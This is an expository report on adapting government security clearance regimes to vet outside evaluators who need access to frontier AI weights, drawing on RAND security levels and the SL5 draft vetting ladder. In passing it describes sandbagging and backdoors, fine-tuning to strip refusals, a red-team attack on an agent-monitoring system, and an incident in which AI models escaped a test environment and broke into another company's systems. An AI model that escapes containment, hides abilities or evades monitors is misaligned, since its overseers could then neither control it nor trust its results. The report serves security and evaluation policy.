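# National security clearance regimes as a model for access to frontier model weights

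## Why outside evaluators need access to weights, and what a clearance regime consists of

A national security clearance regime is the set of rules by which a state decides who may handle its secrets, in which organisations and rooms they may do so, and what happens to those who leak. The companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar problem. They have begun to let outside evaluators look inside models that a rival company or a hostile state would want. These evaluators are people or organisations that do not work for the developer and that test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Someone with that access could leak or steal the model. The question is which parts of the clearance regime could govern these evaluators, and whether the added security would justify losing some of them.

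### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more, stored in ordinary files. To answer a prompt, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Anyone with the files and enough chips can therefore run the model without the developer.

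Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are separate from its weights. The developer screens prompts and answers with classifiers, bans abusive accounts and monitors the logs, but none of these safeguards come with a copy of the weights. A copy does retain the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds it can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could do this to the models whose weights it publishes, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. The warning applies at least as well to stolen weights, since the developer may not know that a copy exists.

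*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the resulting conflict in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists whenever $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$, meaning that the two sets overlap. Weights and other internals belong to both. The owner guards them because training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars even by the estimates of the time, and because a leak could enable misuse or harm national security. The evaluator wants them because they permit stronger tests. Evaluators also have information to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train on them and invalidate the test, and questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. Clearing the evaluator's staff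 protects the developer's information but doesn't keep the evaluator's questions private.

### What prompting cannot show

When a model refuses to help design a pathogen, an evaluator can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned not to share it. An evaluator who can only prompt the model can try to get an answer by rewording the request, but a failed attempt proves little, because another wording might have worked.

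Fine-tuning can uncover an ability that a model doesn't show in ordinary testing. The evaluator trains the model on a modest set of questions with full answers, which changes the weights, and then tests it on new questions. If the score jumps, the model probably already had the ability. However, a large training set could teach the model the material instead of uncovering it, so the result is most convincing when the training examples contain none of the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning is also the first thing a thief would do with stolen weights, so this test is close to the right one for estimating how bad a theft would be.

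Evaluators can also read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way from prompt to answer. One hope is to catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. An evaluator records the activations while the model gives some answers known to be honest and others known to be lies, trains a small classifier (a "probe") to tell the two apart, and runs it on new answers. More prompting may not reveal sandbagging, because the transcript of a model that sandbags well looks just like that of a model that can't do the task. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, pose a similar difficulty because a tester who works by prompting has to hit on the trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026), a work on defending models against such tampering, reports that methods with access to the weights can often detect backdoors that prompting misses,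 though a full search of a frontier model is expensive.

The need to remove safeguards is a weaker argument for weight access than it looks. The developer can switch off its classifiers and supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse, which the evaluator can prompt through an ordinary interface. But as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer could swap one version for another between the test and the release. The evaluator also has to take the developer's word that the helpful-only version is as capable as the original, unless it can check by fine-tuning.

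*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to prompting through an API (the interface by which software sends requests to a model) did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, it is unclear how much the weights contributed. The paper also cites a comparison in which probes on model internals only weakly outperformed black-box methods at detecting deception.

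Their own experiments varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a probe the auditor could train. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and probe size mattered more than access to layers. For catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. For detecting lies in four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, seeing one hidden layer was crucial but seeing more was not, and more access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the probe's training data. None of these tasks tested for dangerous knowledge or let the auditor fine-tune the model, so they provide little evidence about the strongest case for weight access. The results do suggest that an evaluator who reads internals may need only a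 few layers, which are easier to guard than the whole model.

### Grades of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into grades. The table summarizes these grades. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, and the chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

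| Grade | What the evaluator can do | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | Tests with the safeguards on, too late to affect the release |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs; at the generous end, also read the raw chain of thought, sample checkpoints, use a helpful-only version and switch off classifiers | Prompted tests of ability, attempts to get round safeguards, a rough ceiling on what the model can do |
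| Grey-box | See the probabilities of possible next words, observe some activations, fine-tune on custom data | More precise scores from fewer samples, fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, some attacks on the internals |
| White-box | See and change all activations, see gradients (how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly), fine-tune toward any chosen objective, inspect the classifiers directly | Probes for lying or sandbagging, the full range of attacks on the internals, the best chance of finding backdoors |

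In a simpler usage, the scale has only two levels, and access is white-box whenever the evaluator can inspect or change a model's internals. By this definition, fine-tuning and reading activations, the two tests that prompting cannot replace, both require white-box access.

No grade of access requires the evaluator to take a copy of the weights. A developer can build an interface that runs the evaluator's tools while the weights stay on its own servers, or it can bring the evaluator on site. "Access to weights" can thus mean a copy on the evaluator's own machine or a query that returns the activations of a single layer, and the two call for very different precautions. An interface can still leak information. According to Charnock and colleagues, next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients might let a skilled evaluator reconstruct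 some of the parameters. They also warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack without stealing anything. Vetting therefore has some value even where the weights never move, and even for evaluators who only send prompts.

### What outside evaluators receive in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access through an API, and that anything deeper was highly limited. They also had little time. The outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With so little time, any vetting of evaluators would have to be finished before the developer offers them the model.

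A few outside organisations gained deeper access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but the investigators could not query the model involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts both visits, but describes the typical evaluation, as of September, as still a test of checkpoints through an API. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators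 are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators often saw only the last checkpoint, shortly before release.

That September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) offer checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire is to analyse model internals. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew in January, no outside evaluator had piloted such white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's analysis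 is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though, and to Mowshowitz the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The new access is tightly limited. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls scoped rules of access. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI, a private company, wrote these limits for a handful of organisations it chose itself,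 while governments have decades of practice in writing such rules for people they do not know.

### The five parts of a clearance regime

The rules protect classified information, which a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed.

A personnel clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. A facility clearance, despite its name, is a similar decision about an organisation rather than a building. Officials consider who owns, controls or influences the organisation, especially from abroad.

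Accredited rooms are rooms the government has approved for handling secrets. The strictest American kind is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), where visitors hand over their phones and other devices, and cleared staff escort anyone who lacks a clearance.

Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see only the secrets that a particular task requires, so a clearance alone does not give access to any secret. Criminal penalties help enforce the other four parts. A person who discloses classified information without authority can go to prison, while breaking a non-disclosure agreement ordinarily leads to a civil suit.

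These parts can be adopted separately. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, collect examples that don't involve state secrets. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to its systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends there. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's own computers and take no copies away. An AI developer could arrange most of this by contract, but a contract could not give it access to government files on an applicant or create a criminal offence. How many of these measures are worth adopting also depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels for weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection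 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

### An example evaluator

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a nonprofit with twelve staff to check whether an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen. The team must fine-tune the model and examine its internals to do this. Seven of the staff are US citizens, including one who has recently used cannabis and another who has parents abroad. Three are nationals of allied countries, and two are Chinese nationals. A foreign foundation supplies 40 percent of the budget, and one board member is British.

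The team might begin by prompting a helpful-only version, then fine-tune the model on harmless biology and test it again, then train probes on its activations to check for capabilities that its answers don't reveal. Most evaluators still get only black-box access, which covers only the prompts. The team also can't list in advance which layers it will want to read, because that depends on the fine-tuning results. Under a clearance regime, the cannabis and the parents would come up when an investigator looks into each person, and the foundation and the board member would come up when officials look into the organisation. The citizenship of five of the twelve would perhaps come up before any investigation starts.

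## Weight-security levels and the vetting they call for

An intelligence service, unlike a hobbyist hacker, might plant an agent among the twelve evaluators. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers by capability and lists the protections that would probably stop each class. The main proposals for vetting people around frontier models build on that list.

### From attack routes to security levels

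RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and collected real cases of break-ins. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking the system that checks logins, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as training a copy on the model's answers), spying on guarded networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planting a candidate for a job.

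The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic defences. Each defence then went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it protects against. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, because defences interact and any one of them can fail.

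The scores for human routes are less reliable than those for hacking, because the experts largely agreed on how feasible hacking is but gave widely varying answers on human intelligence. They did agree that insiders are a significant danger.

A recruiter doesn't have to reveal who he works for, which makes his job easier. As RAND explains, he can tailor his story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI should advance more slowly about a scheme that would supposedly slow it. Many people who test models for dangerous abilities hold that view openly, and a recruiter could learn it from their blog posts. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to US policy in Central America, and she spied from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

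The table lists the attackers each level should stop and its main personnel requirements. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic security training; access only for relevant groups of employees, with a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular training and mock phishing attacks; the whole relevant development team may have access |
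| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme; caps on the number of people with access; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | An advanced insider-threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors and others with influence |
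| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Supervised access for everyone; protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material; safeguards equal to those for Top Secret intelligence |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 introduces an insider-threat programme, an organised effort to spot signs that someone with access might steal or sabotage. Such a programme could include background checks, but in RAND's summary of the levels the word "vetting" appears only at SL4, where it concerns investors and other people of influence. The summary includes government secrecy standards for the most sensitive intelligence only at SL5.

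The caps at SL3 depend on the kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

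Vetting matters less for researchers who work under a limit on outgoing data than for people who have no such limit or who can authorise copies. RAND suggests a quota of about 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. A large model may fill 1,000 GB, but a thief could compress the weights or take only part of them, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. One dishonest researcher would then need 100 months to copy 100 GB, and fifty working together would need two. If all twelve evaluators in the example were spies, they would need more than eight months, about twice as long as Apollo Research is spending at OpenAI. A spy on a short visit would therefore have little chance of copying the weights, provided that nobody finds a way round the interface.

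However, an evaluator may not be able to work under a quota. RAND warns that many existing methods, including popular software for studying a model's internals, expose the full weights and so don't fit any of its approved interfaces. The quota would also stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

### Where the developers stand

No developer has reached SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet do so, and that anyone who wanted to would probably need help from national security agencies. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated project page from the Institute for Security and Technology, current best practice still falls short, and developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The institute has a stake in the project, since its chief executive co-leads it, according to his co-leader's 2025 talk *Security*.

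The available chips support the assessment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the gaps in commercial AI hardware as of March. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and the makers of such chips did not promise protection against physical attacks.

None of these assessments assigns a level to a named developer, so it is harder to tell which of the lower levels each company has reached. The companies' promises by mid-2025 were modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo reports that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially raise someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism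 significantly more likely. These commitments don't measure the companies' actual security, and both companies' models have become far more capable since.

A developer gains most from strictly vetting outsiders when its own security level already blocks easier ways to steal the weights. RAND stresses that strong defences against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defences against another. If a foreign intelligence service can hack a developer directly, it has little reason to spend years cultivating an evaluator.

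### The SenL ladder

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI appear in the acknowledgements, though this doesn't mean they endorse the text. The draft is version 0.1 and is not binding.

Version 0.1 assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It is written mainly for a company that has almost automated AI research, and so earns more by using its best model for in-house research than by serving it to customers. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, so this version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

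The draft sets up five sensitivity levels for personnel, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues consider this system the closest that private companies can feasibly come to a government clearance programme. The company assigns each position a level based on its access to the protected models and to critical security systems. It reviews these assignments every year and whenever a position's duties change significantly.

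Everyone at SenL-1 or above fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on Standard Form 86, the long questionnaire the US government uses to begin a clearance investigation. The private version asks for a similarly full account of a person's background, but the company can use only sources legally available to a private employer.

Staff at SenL-1, which covers ordinary corporate access, and at SenL-2 sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. The company periodically checks their criminal records and audits their accounts. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4, staff must also give notice of travel and acknowledge that some actions require a second person's approval. From SenL-4 up, interviewers ask the applicant and referees about the applicant's character and reliability.

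SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. They follow special protocols, work under intensive monitoring and accept restrictions on what they may do after they leave. At least one of them must take part whenever two people jointly authorise an operation on the weights. Only custodians may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

The company screens people again every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. The interval differs by only five months between the lowest and highest levels, and the higher levels are stricter mainly in their interviews, monitoring and duties.

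### Whether a company can vet against a state

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and list its adequacy among their draft's main open questions. A company can check court records and call references, but a foreign intelligence service that prepared a candidate years in advance would presumably have given him a clean record and good references. The requirement that two people approve sensitive operations is partly a safeguard in case vetting misses such a candidate. The draft also leaves open whether companies could carry out the planned monitoring in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

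If private checks prove too weak, the draft suggests that developers seek government help through classified contracts, information-sharing or new legislation. An unofficial working copy of a later revision, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two options. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and judges applicants, which would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The other is for companies to run the SenL ladder themselves, preferably with some information from the government. The revision describes vetting at the highest levels as an area of active research.

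*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) proposes government-supported vetting and monitoring for private staff with access to sensitive AI systems. It argues that standard commercial checks leave some insider risks uncovered. The proposal ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness on the paper's agenda and outside the top ten for importance.

The rankings began with interviews of senior experts. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the most promising ideas at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The measure of cost-effectiveness weighed importance against the effort required, including organisational complexity and the need for coordination, and took account of how much others were already doing. Because so few people did the scoring, the tenth-place ranking of background checks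 is weak evidence that they deserve priority over the idea ranked eleventh.

The authors also disclose commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells model evaluations, security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of the three hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the study, and the company could profit from several of the recommendations. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. RAND's reviewers received these disclosures before assessing the paper. The authors do not list background checks among the recommendations that could benefit Irregular's business, but Irregular is an outside evaluator, so its own staff might one day have to pass them.

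Nevo's essay treats vetting as one part of a much larger programme. The White House would lead a two-to-three-year national sprint on hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations, to give the country the option of SL5. The federal cybersecurity agency would design the screening of AI staff with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles clearance investigations, and would try not to slow hiring too much. Nevo expects this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The comparison is useful because the commission regulates private companies whose workers could do great harm.

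The essay's economic argument applies well to vetting. A developer bears only part of the damage when a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, so it has too little reason to pay for security. It also puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals don't. For example, an engineer with several job offers may not wait for one company to interview former flatmates. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers.

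The essay also calls for faster security clearances for key people in industry, but the purpose of these clearances is to let them read classified warnings about threats to AI systems.

Several of the same people wrote these texts, so their agreement on the need for government checks is not independent confirmation, though the writers are well placed to know the subject. Sella Nevo is the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report and a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and also wrote the essay on the sprint. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, co-wrote both the RAND report and the priorities paper. The SL5 draft acknowledges two of his colleagues.

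### Outsiders under rules for employees

RAND's levels restrict outsiders' access to the weights but also require outsiders to test the developer's security. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and SL4 includes a measure to prevent third-party access. The word "service" suggests suppliers more than visiting researchers, but the summary makes no exception for people who evaluate models. From SL2 onwards, an accredited outside organisation must test the developer's defences, and at SL3 an elite external team gets to see the system's design and code. These outsiders look for weaknesses in the security system. RAND doesn't say whether someone who looks for dangerous abilities in the model could be admitted on similar terms, or whether the twelve evaluators would count towards the caps of 100, 50 and 20.

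The SL5 draft requires that vendors in a secure area have a custodian beside them the whole time and that everything they do be logged. It assigns outside developers of critical components a sensitivity level of their own. Its personnel section does not mention evaluators, but either rule could apply to them. If the twelve evaluators were treated as unvetted visitors, each would need a continuous escort from among the developer's most trusted staff. If the developer assigned them sensitivity levels instead, they would have to complete the screening before starting work, or work under extra controls until it was done.

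Several of the duties suit evaluators poorly. Restrictions on second jobs and later employment make sense for an engineer whom a rival might hire away. But METR has tested models from four rival developers, which it could not do if it had to avoid a developer's competitors. Insider-threat programmes are also harder to apply, because the federal guidance reproduced in the draft recommends checking personnel records for early warnings, such as lasting resentment or quarrels with colleagues. An evaluator's records belong to the evaluator's employer, so the developer would have to ask for them or do without. And if the developer runs the vetting, it decides who is fit to inspect it, a conflict of interest that doesn't arise when it vets its own engineers.

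Government-backed checks could avoid that conflict, but it is unclear whom they would cover. The ranking by Gekker and colleagues describes the proposal as covering "sensitive private personnel", which could include an evaluator's staff, but the heading of the chapter section on it narrows this to "sensitive AI lab personnel". Nevo's essay proposes screening AI personnel with access to sensitive systems, which could also include evaluators. However, it would limit physical entry to the proposed SL5 data centres to vetted people who are necessary for their operation. This could exclude evaluators, since a data centre can operate without anyone testing the models inside it.

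The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a British defence think tank, maps types of third-party access to the security risks they bring, in work supported by Google. It proposes that the field agree on common tiers of access. RUSI starts from the access an outsider needs, whereas the SenL ladder starts from a position inside the company.

Outsiders who work inside a company also learn things that a data quota can't stop them from taking away. In a later report, RAND extends its security levels to algorithmic insights, the technical ideas that help a developer build better models. These exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers the problem manageable and suggests that most leading developers may already take the measures at the lower levels. But a good engineer can remember an idea after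 hearing it once, which nobody could do with a terabyte of weights. An evaluator who works among the developer's researchers with an employee's access may pick up many more of these ideas than one who sends prompts from outside. Vetting embedded evaluators may therefore do more to protect the ideas than the weights.

The SL5 draft would require checks on evaluators' materials as well as their backgrounds. It requires a developer to hold all incoming data, including prompts and evaluation sets, in a separate area and screen it for attacks on the model. A test of a model's safeguards may consist almost entirely of such attacks, so the screening system would flag them and human reviewers would have to decide whether to release them. The developer would therefore see the test questions in advance.

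Five of the twelve evaluators are not US citizens, and the draft has no settled procedure for them. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for foreign nationals and overseas offices as an open question. An American company can fairly easily check the court records of someone who has always lived in Ohio, but for someone who grew up in Chengdu it may have little more than the form and the referees the applicant chose.

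## Personnel clearance: how a person is investigated and judged

A government clearance is an attractive way to vet evaluators because the government can consult files that a company can't. But the process is slow, and it exists for people who do government work.

### Sponsorship and the questionnaire

An applicant for an American security clearance needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a company with a facility clearance, and a job that requires access to classified information. A private developer's weights are not classified, so an evaluator who needs to see them can apply only if their other work requires such access.

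An agency may be able to vet people who test a frontier model without access to classified information. The government judges applicants under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints. The directive also covers "sensitive positions", meaning work within or in support of an agency through which someone could materially harm national security, whether or not they see classified information. If an agency hired twelve evaluators to test a model on its behalf, it could arguably designate their positions as sensitive and vet them under the same standards. If the developer hired them directly, the agency would have no position to designate.

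Applicants begin with Standard Form 86, the questionnaire that the SL5 Task Force imitated in its "Private SF-86". They list their homes, jobs and schools for the past ten years, name their relatives and foreign contacts, and disclose foreign travel, arrests, debts and drug use. They also sign releases that let investigators obtain their records. Knowingly giving a false answer is punishable by up to five years in prison, and refusing to answer normally ends the application.

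The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting, describes a replacement form in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire merges three older forms and asks simpler questions. According to the report, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, after starting with the updates that people file every five years. The council wants all applicants to use the new form by September 2027, so for now a new applicant should expect the old one.

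### The investigation

Investigators look more deeply into people who could do more harm. The government is replacing its five tiers of investigation with three, for low, moderate and high risk. A Secret clearance falls under moderate risk and a Top Secret clearance under high risk. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency to get approval to investigate under the new standards, and the others have until the end of September 2027.

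For a Secret clearance, investigators rely mostly on records from police, courts, credit agencies and the government's own files. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant, relatives, friends, neighbours, and past and present employers and colleagues, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. A neighbour may mention a foreign partner or a gambling habit that isn't in any database.

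Nobody has settled which clearance level an evaluator of frontier models would need. RAND asks for safeguards at SL5 equal to those for Top Secret intelligence, which suggests that anyone with unrestricted access to the weights of an SL5 model would need a Top Secret clearance. An evaluator whose only access is through an interface that caps outgoing data could do less harm, so a Secret clearance might be enough.

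DCSA carries out most investigations and, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025), makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the agency is trying to use AI for small decisions within a background check and then pass the results to a human. Faster investigations would only partly solve the problem of delays for contractors, whose employees now spend longer waiting for a decision than under investigation.

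### How adjudicators decide

When the investigation ends, an adjudicator weighs the results under thirteen guidelines. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each one lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can offset it. The table shows the six that seem most likely to matter for people who test AI models.

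| Guideline | What raises a concern | What can offset it |
|---|---|---|
| B: Foreign influence | Contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague that creates a heightened risk of pressure; large financial interests abroad | The country and the relationship make a conflict of loyalties unlikely; deep, long-standing ties to the United States; only casual contact |
| C: Foreign preference | Concealing a foreign passport; taking a post in a foreign government | Dual citizenship that comes only from birth or parentage, with no sign of preferring the other country |
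| E: Personal conduct | Lying on the form; releasing an employer's confidential information; breaking a written promise to an employer | Correcting an omission before anyone raises it; a minor lapse long ago |
| F: Finances | Unpaid debts or taxes; wealth with no known source | Causes beyond the person's control; a repayment plan that the person keeps to |
| H: Drugs | Use that federal law forbids; a stated intention to continue | Use that was rare or long ago; a pattern of abstinence and a signed promise to maintain it |
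| L: Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation, or for any organisation that publishes on defence or protected technology | A security office finds no conflict; the person gives up the activity |

Guideline E could count against someone who left an AI company and broke a confidentiality agreement to warn the public about a model. Guideline L could apply to all twelve evaluators, since their employer publishes its findings about dangerous technology. A security office would have to review such work but would probably find no conflict, especially if the government wanted it done.

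The adjudicator weighs all the reliable information the government has about the applicant, good and bad, rather than adding up points. SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept. For any troubling conduct, the adjudicator considers how serious and how recent it was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether someone could use it for blackmail, and whether it is likely to happen again. One serious problem can be enough for refusal, as can several small ones that together suggest poor judgment. Neither mental health counselling alone nor a polygraph examiner's unsupported reading of the charts can count against an applicant.

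Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, which makes sense when an agency can give the job to somebody else. But few people can train a probe to detect sandbagging in a frontier model, and if the government turns one of them away, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Adjudicators do not ordinarily weigh that loss. Officials can grant a waiver when the benefit of clearing someone clearly outweighs the concern, but experts consulted by the Institute for Law & AI said agencies use waivers case by case, without consistent standards. A clearance regime for evaluators would need a standard way to weigh what the country loses by refusing someone.

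### How long it takes and what it costs

The newest figures cover roughly the spring and early summer of 2026. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports the processing times that DCSA presented to an industry advisory committee. These times are the closest guide to what an evaluator would face, because its staff would probably be processed as contractors. The council's figures cover the whole executive branch, and its start-to-finish times leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

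| Average time in days | Secret (moderate risk) | Top Secret (high risk) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees, start to finish | 197 | 243 | ClearanceJobs |
| Investigation only | 59 | 97 | ClearanceJobs |
| Adjudication only | 117 | 126 | ClearanceJobs |
| Executive branch, start to finish, fastest 90 percent (projected) | 82 | 146 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Government's target, start to finish | 40 | 75 | Performance Accountability Council |
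| Preliminary decision to let someone start work | 11 | 24 | Performance Accountability Council |

A Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes eight months on average, far longer than an outside evaluation usually lasts.

The official numbers are also less reliable than they look. For the same quarter, the Performance Accountability Council's main report puts DCSA's backlog of investigations at 121,000 cases, while a companion document, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), puts it at more than 152,000. The two also give different figures for how long investigations take. *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on a job board's blog, reports that Congress's audit office, the GAO, found errors in 36 of the 42 official timeliness statistics it sampled. The GAO also found that average times for a first Top Secret clearance tended to lengthen between fiscal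 years 2022 and 2025. Investigations have sped up since late 2025, but the backlog is growing again. It stood at 100,696 at the end of March, according to the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

Even agencies that badly need technical staff have to wait for clearances. In September, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AI evaluators would join the same queue unless the government gave them priority over its own prospective hires.

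Many people start work before the process ends. An agency can grant an interim clearance if a first look at the form and some quick checks turn up nothing worrying. The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the latest round. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some agencies restrict access to secrets so heavily for people on interim clearances that the clearance loses much of its use. An interim clearance would be similarly limited for an evaluator if it let them enter the building but not access the weights.

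Cost matters less. The institute says a first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000, and the government pays even when the applicant works for a contractor. Clearing all seven US citizens at the example evaluator would cost at least $35,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford if the government asked it to pay.

### After the clearance

Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders every few years. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, in favour of continuous vetting. Computers now check criminal, financial and other records for as long as someone holds a clearance, and raise an alert when something changes. This can reveal an arrest or a large new debt within days, whereas a reinvestigation might have found it years later.

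DCSA monitors about 984,000 contractor employees at its current standard. They are roughly a quarter of everyone it monitors at that standard, which implies a total of about 3.9 million people. That total is only a rough guide to the number of clearance holders, because it also includes some government workers in positions of public trust that don't involve national security.

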